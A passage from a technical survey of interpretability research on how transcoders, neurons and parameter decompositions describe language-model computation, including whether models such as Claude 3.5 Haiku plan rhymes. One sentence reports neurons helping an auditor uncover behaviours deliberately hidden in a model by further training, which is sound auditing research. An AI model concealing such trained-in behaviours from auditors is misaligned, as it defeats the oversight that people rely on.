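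In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a larger model, the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. Their transcoder activates 360 features per token and can distribute them freely among the layers, so an even split would give each layer 10. Most of layers 10 to 22 received 12 to 14, with a peak of 14.4 at layer 16. These middle layers are also the hardest to reconstruct. Layer 3 received 13.8, far more than its low error would suggest, and the last layer received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high number in early layers to the incentive that Lange and colleagues describe, which arises because extra decoder vectors count little towards sparsity. In this model, the incentive shifts features towards earlier layers, but most of the middle layers still receive more than an even share.

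A feature's decoder vectors are also poor evidence that several layers share a computation. *fmxcoders* examines standard crosscoders, whose features can read from many layers. The features' decoder vectors were spread evenly across layers, but on average only one or two layers effectively determined whether a feature was active.

Intermediate steps do appear in some graphs. In one that Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe, Gemma 2 2B completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Features for Texas activate features for saying "Austin", but there are also direct paths from Dallas to Austin. In a cross-layer graph, such a direct path could be a real shortcut in the model or the result of the transcoder skipping an intermediate step. The difference matters for predicting the model's behavior. If its answer depends on Texas as an intermediate value, a text stating that Dallas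 now belongs to another state might change the capital it names. The answer would be less likely to change if it came from a fixed association between Dallas and Austin.

### Two accounts of a software licence

The MIT licence, a software licence that appears word for word in a great many files, grants the right to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies of the software. Lange and colleagues studied how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "and/or" and got different explanations from the two kinds of transcoder.

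In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features combine to make "sell" almost certain. One promotes all forms of the word, such as "sold" and "selling". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more verbs of that form, such as "build" and "install". The first group receives input from features for "and/or" and for software licences, and some directly from the licence's words. The researchers concluded that the model relies on general grammar and adds a small correction for the memorised text.

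The cross-layer graph also has a feature for outputting forms of "sell", and another that is active at exactly the commas in this list of verbs. But these two features connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which either identify single words or are active almost everywhere. The researchers found no counterpart to the group for lists of present-tense verbs. Someone who had only this graph would conclude that the model had memorised the licence and made little use of general grammar.

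To test whether the verb group reflects something real, the researchers had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 controls. The features were active at the expected positions in 11 of the 20 prompts and in none of the controls. Reversing the features at 0.7 times their normal activity made Gemma continue the licence with "selling" instead of "sell". On a licence the researchers had invented, the same intervention shifted the predictions from the present tense to forms such as "publishing" and "printing". So the direction controls verb form in text the model can't have memorised.

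This is good evidence that Gemma is sensitive to the direction, but weaker evidence about how it completes the MIT licence. The researchers changed features in layers 22 and 25, close to the output. Pushing against present-tense verbs there could turn "sell" into "selling" whether the model produced "sell" from grammar or from memory. The features also missed nine of the 20 lists, so they don't cover the general category completely. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer account may be correct. The model might use a shallow lookup table for the licence, and the intermediate structure might be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

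Another reason for caution is that the transcoder for Olah's absolute value network learned a feature for a repeated input that the original layer did not treat specially. Either kind of transcoder could do the same with repeated text such as the MIT licence. Lange also said in the discussion that cross-layer transcoders fail on memorised sequences, which ought to be the easiest case, and that the researchers couldn't yet explain why.

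### Attempts to keep the missing steps

Lange and colleagues think the most promising remedy is a sparsity penalty that applies to each decoder vector separately, as in the 2024 crosscoders, but they had not tested it. A commenter who had tried it on transcoders for Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active features were distributed across layers. The penalty was also harder to tune, because the decoder vectors varied more in length. The experiment was informal and measured only where features were active, so it doesn't show whether the new penalty preserves intermediate steps.

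Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would also cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, so training would take much less compute. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues tested windows of this kind on crosscoders in 2024. The training objective improved steadily as the window grew from one layer to the whole model, and no small window captured most of the benefit. They did not measure faithfulness, which might improve even if the objective gets worse. But a window can't prevent short skips. The shortcut in the XOR network crosses only one layer boundary, so even a window of two layers would allow it.

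Researchers could also force the transcoder to spread its active features more evenly across layers. Zhuo and colleagues in effect tried this by training a version that had to activate exactly 10 features in every layer. It reconstructed the MLP outputs almost as well as the version without this constraint, leaving 27.6% of the variance unexplained compared with 27.1%. Its replacement score was 0.58 instead of 0.62. However, having active features in every layer doesn't guarantee that they correspond to the original model's steps. Lange and colleagues warn that such a constraint may produce spurious features in layers that do little computation.

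Jacobian matching, which Olah proposed for single layers, would detect the missing step in the XOR network. When the answer is true, the original's second layer has a slope of 1 from e to i, while the transcoder's second layer has a slope of 0 because none of its features are active. But the same comparison would penalise the merged Copenhagen feature. If each MLP in the original chain amplifies its input, each has a nonzero slope, which a transcoder that merged the chain into layer 1 would fail to match. A training loss that penalises skipped steps in this way also penalises merging repeated steps, and that merging was the reason for using cross-layer transcoders.

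Instead of changing the training, researchers can test particular claims in the original model. Lange and colleagues suggest breaking the connection between two layers, so that the later one no longer receives what the earlier one computed for the feature in question. The behaviour should survive if the layers work in parallel and fail if the later layer depends on the earlier one's result. This test can't distinguish a layer that computes a new step from one that merely amplifies "Copenhagen", because both depend on earlier layers. To tell them apart, Lange and colleagues propose checking the direction in which the layer writes, which should be largely unrelated to its input feature if the layer computes something new. But in the 2024 crosscoders, a persisting feature could change direction too, so the distinction between repeating a feature and computing a new one is sometimes a matter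 of degree.

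## Transcoder features that match single neurons

None of the features that the cross-layer transcoder learned on the XOR network matched a neuron in that network. But in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski found that many features in publicly available transcoders for language models are rough copies of single neurons. The case that a feature corresponds to a part of the original model is stronger when the feature resembles a neuron in this way, but researchers could have studied that neuron directly, without training a transcoder.

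### Matching a feature to a neuron

Neurons in most recent open models are more complicated than the ReLU neurons in the earlier examples. Each one reads two directions from the residual stream, a "gate" direction and an "up" direction. If g and u are the dot products of the input with these two vectors, the neuron's activation is

- a = σ(g) × u

The function σ is close to zero when g is well below zero, and close to g when g is well above zero. The gate therefore mostly determines whether the neuron is active, and u determines the sign of its activation. The neuron outputs a fixed vector multiplied by a.

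A neuron with a gate vector and an up vector has two input directions, while a feature's encoder vector is a single direction. When g is large, a is roughly g × u, so its slope with respect to the input is u times the gate vector plus g times the up vector. If g and u are both 4, the activation is 16 and the slope points along the sum of the two vectors. If g is 4 and u is −4, the activation is −16 and the slope points along the up vector minus the gate vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations, and give each unit a single input direction.

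A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder vector aligns closely with a neuron's input direction and whose decoder vector aligns closely with the same neuron's output direction. The threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so the match can be loose. But it is far closer than chance, since two random vectors with 2,560 entries, the size used in Google's open model Gemma 3 4B, would usually have a cosine within 0.04 of zero. In most of the transcoders, the features that match a neuron form a visibly separate cluster, although the best cutoff varied from 0.6 to 0.9.

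The features also tend to be active when their neurons are. If we pick one token on which a neuron feature is active and one on which it isn't, the neuron's activation distinguishes them about 98% of the time for the median feature. However, the feature is typically active on only about a third as many tokens as its neuron.

### Common in late layers and rarer in early ones

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. The table gives the share of neuron features in seven of them, averaged over each half of the model's layers, using a threshold of 0.7.

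| Original model | Share of all features, late half | Share of active features, early half | Share of active features, late half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.6% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.7% | 43% | 35% |

Neuron features are a small share of most transcoders, but they account for a much larger share of activations because they are active more than ten times as often as other features on average. The paper's main finding is that they account for over half of all activations in late layers. In the table's averages, they account for over half in seven of the 13 transcoders and for 14% to 48% in the other six. Using a looser threshold and looking at a single layer gives higher figures, such as 82.8% two-thirds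 of the way through Gemma 3 27B. In Gemma 3 4B, the share starts near zero in the first layers and passes 50% around the middle.

Attribution graphs show a similar pattern. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the feature nodes for every transcoder tested except one, where they made up about 38%. In the first third, their share was never above 33%, and it fell further when the researchers pruned the graphs more heavily. A node near the output is therefore more likely to correspond to a single neuron than a node near the input, even though both look the same in the graph.

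Features in cross-layer transcoders may match single neurons less closely. In two open cross-layer transcoders, features that wrote more to later layers aligned less closely with their nearest neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the model and layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. The pattern is consistent with the shortcut that Lange and colleagues found, but legitimate merging might also produce it, because a feature that represents several "Copenhagen" neurons in successive layers need not closely match any one of them.

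### What reappears after retraining

If a transcoder's features come from the original model, a second transcoder that differs only in its random starting point, or seed, should learn the same features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, each with exactly 64 active features per token. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the first feature.

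With about 32,000 features, 94% of the neuron features recurred in a second run, but only about 9% of the others did. With a million features, the figures were 91% and about 1%. The million-feature transcoder had 22,000 recurring features in total, close to the 20,480 units that the layer's 10,240 neurons provide when each sign counts separately. Enlarging the transcoder therefore added hundreds of thousands of features that a second run would not reproduce. The recurring features supplied only 13.7% of the million-feature transcoder's activity.

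Many of the other features had barely changed during training. The median cosine between their final encoder vectors and their random starting vectors was 0.48, compared with about zero for neuron features. The researchers then started a transcoder's encoder vectors at the directions of neurons, and most stayed there. In the resulting transcoder, 92% of features had an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% after an ordinary start. Training reached the same loss sooner. Since two transcoders with very different features can reach the same loss, a good loss is weak evidence that either set of features is the right one.

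These results come from transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active. Results differ for JumpReLU, the kind of threshold that Ameisen and colleagues used. A JumpReLU transcoder with about 262,000 features had roughly 67,000 that recurred in training with a different seed but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 recurring features match no single neuron. Most of the features in use also moved well away from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron. The abstract's claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP is therefore too strong for these transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they cannot explain the additional recurring features.

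### Which features respond as the layer does

Olah proposed comparing a transcoder's Jacobian with that of the original MLP, and Shabalin and Piotrowski use this comparison to test existing transcoders. Each active feature adds its own matrix to the transcoder's Jacobian, so they can add up the matrices for any subset of features and compare the sum with the original MLP's Jacobian.

At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3 for the full transcoder, about the same for the neuron features alone, and only about 0.05 for the remaining features alone. When the researchers instead kept the same number of strongest neurons as the transcoder had active features, the similarity in late layers was as high or higher.

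Some of this follows from the definition. The MLP's Jacobian is a sum of one matrix per neuron, so a feature that shares a neuron's input and output directions will contribute roughly the right matrix. The other features add little, which is more informative because a feature that accurately combined several neurons should also improve the match. Even the full transcoder responds to small changes quite differently from the original MLP, since a similarity of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. Olah would not expect a perfect match in a layer with superposition, and the researchers did not test large changes.

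### A worse fit that predicts better

Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoders with a simpler method that keeps the most active neurons and sets the rest to zero. Transcoders did better on both reconstruction error and the match in final predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result on Gemma 3 4B. When they kept only the most active neurons at each token, the reconstruction error was above 1, which is worse than always predicting the layer's average output, and the final predictions were far from the original model's.

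They then multiplied each layer's pruned output by a trained matrix, which started as the identity so that it initially changed nothing. This correction brought the neurons' predictions closer to the original model's than the transcoders' were, as measured by KL divergence, though the neurons' reconstruction error was still substantially higher. The pattern held across the models they tested. Adding further trained terms reduced the reconstruction error but did not improve the predictions.

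A worse fit can give better predictions because reconstruction error weights each direction of the output by its size, whether or not later layers use it. Suppose a layer's output is (10, 1) and only the second number affects the model's prediction. A stand-in that outputs (10, 0) has a squared error of only about 1% of the output's squared length (1 out of 101), but it loses the number the prediction depends on, whereas one that outputs (0, 1) has an error of about 99% and leaves the prediction unchanged. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour.

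The comparison favours neurons in one respect, because the researchers trained the correction partly to match the original model's predictions, whereas transcoder training usually rewards only reconstruction and sparsity. The improved neuron model also combines original parts with learned ones, since the correction adds about 6.5 million trained parameters per layer in Gemma 3 4B. The two groups' results are compatible, since Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with neurons that had no such correction.

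Attribution graphs with 10 to 100 units per token also traced more of the influence on the output back to the prompt when built from the Gemma Scope transcoders than when built from neurons. Transcoders that keep a fixed number of active features did not have this advantage over neurons.

### Phrases and weak activations

Some concepts have their own transcoder feature but no neuron of their own. Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", and searched the first six layers for the single neuron or transcoder feature that best distinguished each phrase from text containing only one of the two words. They then checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the phrases when they used features from a Gemma Scope transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, and for none when they used neurons. Small groups of neurons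 could distinguish the phrases almost perfectly, so the neurons did contain the information.

It is less clear that the original model has a unit for each phrase. A sparsity penalty favors giving a common phrase its own feature, as happened with the repeated point in the absolute value network. The result also depends on how researchers train the transcoder. On Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary transcoder scored 2.6%, one with a different training objective scored 21.7%, and neurons scored 0.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent such features exist in the original model. The number of neurons may also matter. In Gemma 4 26B, which has about 92,000 neurons per layer, neurons in the early layers scored 20.1%.

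Neurons also become harder to interpret when they are only moderately active. In one test, a language model saw ten texts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, and had to decide which unit a further text activated. It did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the texts came from the units' strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when they came from the full range of activations.

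A transcoder can sometimes separate meanings that a single neuron mixes. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three layer-22 neurons are active, but each has several meanings, so none is specific to red. The transcoder has features that combine two to four neurons and respond only to red. These features may correctly describe what a few neurons do together, even though none of them matches a single neuron.

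In arithmetic, single neurons seem to be enough to explain what some transcoder features do. Researchers had traced two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found features in three open transcoders that match these neurons and have similar patterns of activity over the grid of addition problems. Removing their contributions lowered addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. The features' grids resemble those Ameisen and colleagues drew for Haiku, but it is unknown whether Haiku's "_6 + _9" features also match single neurons.

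### Tracing circuits in neurons

Arora and colleagues traced circuits in Llama 3.1 8B without a transcoder. They used a standard test of subject-verb agreement, in which the model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They selected the neurons that mattered most on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns, then tested those neurons on 40 new pairs.

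Faithfulness and completeness measure the quality of a circuit. For faithfulness, the researchers set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation and measure how much of the model's preference for the right verb remains. Suppose the full model prefers "are" by 4 points, and by 1 point when all neurons are at their averages. If the circuit alone gives 3.7 points, its faithfulness is (3.7 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.9. For completeness, they set only the circuit's neurons to their averages. If 1.3 points remain, the same formula gives 0.1. A perfect completeness score is 0, which means that the neurons outside the circuit can't do the circuit's job.

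About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both scores, so circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of autoencoder features. Neurons had done worse in earlier comparisons partly because those used the entries of the MLP's output vector instead of the neurons' activations. Each output entry mixes contributions from all neurons, and circuits built from the entries were about 100 times larger. The researchers also estimated each neuron's importance with a better method, which freezes the attention patterns and parts of the nonlinearities, much as the local replacement model does, and needs only one backward pass.

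Arora and colleagues use the frozen version only to choose the neurons and run the tests on the original model, so a good score can't come from a stand-in that imitates the model for the wrong reasons. The autoencoder circuits, by contrast, could include reconstruction errors as extra units. But subject-verb agreement is a simple behaviour with only two relevant answers, and a small circuit for it doesn't guarantee that other behaviours have small circuits.

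### How many neurons a model needs

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire studied whether neurons are usable on a larger scale, using the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of many small MLPs. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in these MLPs to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also looked at each neuron's role in circuits, not just the texts that activate it, and found that most neurons have a single role or one dominant role.

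The researchers also tested whether a neuron's activations can be predicted from a short description of it. A language model that read the description could distinguish texts that activate the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. This test is rather easy, because random texts usually have nothing to do with the neuron. In a harder test, they removed a neuron's strong activations and replaced them with values that a language model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The descriptions could also be used to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

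According to Cammarata's essay accompanying this work, a neuron can look as if it mixes unrelated things because it extends from one case to neighbouring ones during training. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 7% of the neurons' positive or negative sides have two related functions and 2–4% are not yet understood.

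inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models and found that the result doesn't carry over to all of them. Allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%. The share falls as models grow, but the number of neurons rises about twentyfold. Gemma 3 27B has 21,504 neurons in each of its 62 layers, so 21.5% comes to nearly 290,000 neurons per token. By comparison, the largest transcoder for Haiku had an average of 235 active features. Shabalin and Piotrowski could manage with 32 to 128 neurons per layer only because of their trained correction, and they allowed a larger loss of accuracy.

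A neuron can still be worth studying if a complete account needs hundreds of thousands of them. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose individual neurons by the texts that activate them and by what they contribute to the output. The neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers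 had hidden in a model through further training.

Shone and Dunlap read what a neuron contributes using the J-lens, a linear map for each layer made by averaging Jacobians over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions add a lot of noise to this average, and they have built an improved version of the lens. The neurons are part of the original model, but their labels still depend on the J-lens, which is imperfect.

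### What makes something a part

Neurons count as parts if the only requirement is presence in the weights. But interference weights, like those that Turner and colleagues measured, are also present and do nothing useful. The same may be true of an early example of superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found an image model in which a car detector seemed to store its signal across several dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks that nothing later in the network uses this combination, in which case it never stored anything.

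Stability across seeds is direct evidence about the transcoder's training but only indirect evidence about the original model, because different runs can learn the same wrong feature. For example, the datapoint feature in the absolute value network lowers the sparsity penalty whatever the random seed, so a second run would probably learn it too. The 54,000 unexplained JumpReLU features could therefore be real structure in the original model or artifacts that every run produces.

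A feature can be unstable across training runs and still reflect something in the model. Suppose two people divide a clock's dial into twelve equal sectors but start from different points. Their sectors won't match, though both have described the same dial. Similarly, if a model represents a quantity along a curve, two transcoders may divide the curve at different places. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that some features that differ between runs may be of this kind. The curve would then be part of the model, and the individual features would be arbitrary sections of it.

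Causal role is the most demanding requirement and the closest to Craver's idea of a working component. With neurons, unlike transcoder features, both experiments that test for mutual manipulability act on something that already exists in the model. But whether a neuron meets the requirement depends on the behaviour in question. A neuron that activates weakly on some prompt is still part of the model, but it may not be part of the mechanism that produces the answer to that prompt.

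Of all transcoder features, neuron features come closest to meeting these three requirements, since they resemble something in the weights, recur in a second run and respond as the layer does. But the neuron is the actual part of the network, and the feature is a selective copy that omits what the neuron does on tokens where the neuron is active and the feature isn't. A feature that combines a few neurons, like those for "red", resembles a supernode of neurons and would have to pass the tests for an abstraction. The case for calling a feature part of the network is weakest when the feature matches no neuron, changes with the seed and contributes almost nothing to the Jacobian.

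### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to build these requirements into the training of the units. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) explains that the units must sum to the original weights and be as simple as possible, and that few of them should be necessary on any given input.

The inputs a model receives can favour one way of splitting its weights over another. For example, we can split a weight matrix that leaves a pair of numbers unchanged into one piece that copies the first number and one that copies the second. We can also split it into one piece that puts the average of the two numbers in both places and one that puts half their difference in both places, with opposite signs. If the model only receives inputs such as (1, 1) and (1, −1), the first split needs both pieces for every input, while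 the second needs only one. A parameter decomposition would therefore use the second.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a new version of the method to a whole language model. They split each weight matrix into components that each read one direction and write one direction. A separate network learns to predict how important each component is on each token, from 0 to 1. A component with importance 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output. Training penalises both the total importance, so that few components are necessary on each token, and differences between the model's output before and after removals.

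The requirement covers every combination of unimportant components because removing all of them at once can hide a mistake. Suppose component A adds 3 to some output and component B subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together would count both as unimportant. Removing either one alone changes the output by 3, so under the requirement both count as important. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the training procedure tests some at random and also searches for the most damaging ones.

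The study's model has four layers and 67 million parameters. Its 24 weight matrices, including those in attention, yielded about 10,000 components that were ever in use, and an average of 205 were important on each token. A transcoder covers only the MLPs, but this method uses the same kind of unit for both MLPs and attention, and some of the components it found span several heads. To test their understanding, the researchers edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons, and the edit had the intended effect.

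The components sum to the original weights only when a remainder is added, which the researchers define as the difference. Like the error nodes in an attribution graph, the remainder makes the match exact by definition. But it is one fixed set of weights instead of a new correction for every prompt, and it is small. Removing it raised the model's loss only from 2.71 to 2.72.

The loss rose more when the researchers also removed the components that the method classifies as unimportant. Keeping only components with an importance above zero gave a loss of 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training compute. The search for damaging combinations did more harm, with the KL divergence from the original's predictions reaching 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Setting all the weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of 67. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete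 robustness to such a search isn't necessarily desirable, but a decomposition that fails this badly has not isolated everything the model relies on.

With the same number of active units, replacing all four MLPs raised the loss less with this method than with transcoders. But the researchers had trained this method on the model's final output and the transcoders on each layer's output. When they trained both on the same objective, this method no longer had a clear advantage, although it depended less on the choice of objective. The same concern applies to the neuron model with the trained correction, because training on final predictions gives a method an advantage when researchers measure those predictions.

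The components also share a problem with neurons, in that some seemed to serve two unrelated computations, one when the dot product with the input was strongly positive and one when it was strongly negative.

In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026), who also worked on the decomposition, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. One of several reasons is that the method found fewer components in use in the MLPs than the model has neurons. The model has 12,288 neurons (four layers of 3,072), and the method found only about 10,000 components in the whole model, including attention. If the MLPs packed many more computations into their neurons than there are neurons, we would expect more components. The count may be too low, however, because the losses show that the important components don't capture everything.

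The method is also limited by scale. Earlier versions had been applied to toy networks and a single layer of GPT-2 small. Some of the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied are for a model with 27 billion parameters, about 400 times as many as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

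## Planning a rhyme: what may be claimed about a production model

The model that Bushnaq and colleagues split into components is tiny compared with commercial models, so published claims about how commercial models work still rest on transcoders and other trained stand-ins. The best-known claim is that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues argued in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). That study, a companion to the circuit tracing paper, uses the same method on about ten of Haiku's behaviours.

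### The rabbit couplet

The prompt is a request for a rhyming couplet, followed by the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku's most likely second line is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to improvise, writing word by word and looking for a sensible rhyme only at the end of the line. But when they traced "rabbit" backwards, they found important features active on the line break after "grab it", before the second line began. Features on the word "it" activate features for rhymes with that sound. These activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", which have arrows to "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line. The graph suggests that Haiku has a shortlist before it starts the line, but doesn't quite show that it has already picked the word.

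The researchers tested this in Haiku itself. They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit", injected a feature for "green" from another poem, and repeated the experiment at each position in the text. The ending changed only when they intervened at the line break. This suggests that the injected vector did not simply make the model say "green", since such a vector ought to work at least as well just before the last word.

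The planned word also affects the words that lead up to it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons, and suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the wording to suit "habit". When the researchers intervened and let Haiku rewrite the whole line, it wrote a different sentence that led to the new word.

Haiku doesn't always seem to plan its rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they don't know whether the transcoder missed the features in the other poems or Haiku wrote those poems without planning. When they injected the "rabbit" and "green" features on a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. If they tried each word once on each poem, that is 35 successes out of 50. One of the lines they show as a success ends in "hare" rather than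 "rabbit", so the scoring may have been lenient.

The 70% figure measures how well the features steer Haiku, not how often Haiku plans. The injected word often overrides the rhyme. After a first line ending in "gentle light", for example, Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of all the prompts they tried on Haiku. The published cases come from that quarter. The researchers call these cases existence proofs and say that the limits of their tools have biased the sample. But they chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they couldn't adjust the diagram to fit the results.

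### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in open models, using a stricter definition. They say a model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context that the word fits into (backward planning).

Both conditions are causal because being able to read a future word from a model's activations isn't enough to show planning. A researcher could predict many future tokens of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but the model wouldn't be planning. Forward planning also doesn't guarantee backward planning. Suppose a model that has read "The capital of Texas" already represents "Austin" and goes on to write "is Austin". The representation may well cause the model to write "Austin", but the model would have written "is" anyway.

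Before a word such as "accountant", where "an" is correct, the two smallest Qwen-3 models always produced "a", while the largest, with 14 billion parameters, produced "an" more than 80% of the time. Mid-sized models had some of the features for the coming noun. Strengthening those features often corrected the models' mistakes, but strengthening random features did not.

One objection is that "an accountant" is in effect one long word, so choosing "an" takes no plan. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the largest model also chooses correctly between "is" and "are" before a number, as in "there is 1 dog left", a phrase that is hard to regard as a single word. Smaller models could work out the number and still write "there are 1 dog".

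Couplets gave a different result. Hanna and Ameisen had a larger Qwen model write 985 first lines on 43 topics, then asked each model under study for a second line. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. Its graphs suggest that it writes most of the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features for being close to a line's end become active and make the model attend to the end of the first line, where it gets the rhyming sound.

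To test forward planning, the researchers reversed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and injected the rhyme features from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, so these features influence the ending.

To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the model's original second line and from the second line it wrote when steered towards a new rhyme. If the model had been writing towards the new rhyme, the steered line should have made that rhyme more likely. But with the steering on, the model was equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either line. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models plan forward in couplets but show little backward planning.

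The difference from Haiku may be real, since Haiku may be more capable and both kinds of planning improved with size in the Qwen models, with forward planning developing sooner. The difference may also come partly from the methods. Hanna and Ameisen's automatic rule for finding rhyme features missed a fair number of them, and it looked for features that stood for sounds, whereas the Haiku features stood for whole words. In a small minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen did find features for a particular upcoming word, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night". When they injected features of this kind into simple stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a suitable phrase around the word.

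The results support the claim that Haiku plans ahead on some poems, but not that language models in general plan their rhymes. How much more one can claim depends on the kind of claim.

### Directions that change the output

The least demanding claim is that changing a model's activations in a certain direction changes its output in a certain way. Adding the "green" direction at the line break often makes Haiku end the line with "green". This would be true even if the transcoder that supplied the direction were a separate model with nothing in common with Haiku, because the researchers added the direction to Haiku's own activations and observed Haiku's own output.

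But such a result doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction. Sutter and colleagues could control Llama's addition through a "carry" variable that the model hardly needed. Suppressing features that are already active, as in the rabbit couplet, is better evidence of normal use than injecting new ones.

A later experiment reached a similar result without a transcoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the carrot line, and the descriptions at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots"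 to "cheese" in the descriptions, converted the original and edited text back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at the line break. When they added it strongly enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

This steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. The prompt is also a poor choice for a replication, because the rabbit couplet had been public for about a year and Opus 4.6 may have seen it in training. A model that had memorised the example would probably also represent "rabbit" at the line break. Still, the experiment supports the narrow claim that this state of the model influences the rhyme, and it doesn't depend on any view of what transcoder features are.

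### Chains of steps

Showing that a model gets from A to C by way of B requires a replacement model with the right intermediate steps, and evidence that changing those steps in the original model has the effects the chain implies.

The standard example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Lindsey and colleagues found a path in Haiku from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and suppressing the "capital" features did the reverse. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

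That is good evidence for both links, but there is also a direct path from Dallas to Austin, and the experiments don't measure how much each path contributes. One way to find out would be to suppress Dallas while holding the Texas features at their normal activity. If "Austin" stayed just as likely, the influence of Dallas would run through Texas, but if it became much less likely, some of that influence would have to bypass Texas.

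The Haiku study also swapped one feature for another, which the experiments on 36+59 did not do. Haiku was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume appeared in 1995, which is 36 + 1959, and the graph contained the same "_6 + _9" feature as the simple sum. Replacing it with a "_9 + _9" feature changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. Suppressing the original feature had only a weak direct effect on the output, and changed the answer mainly through the later features for the sum. A specific digit is much harder to predict correctly by luck than a general weakening.

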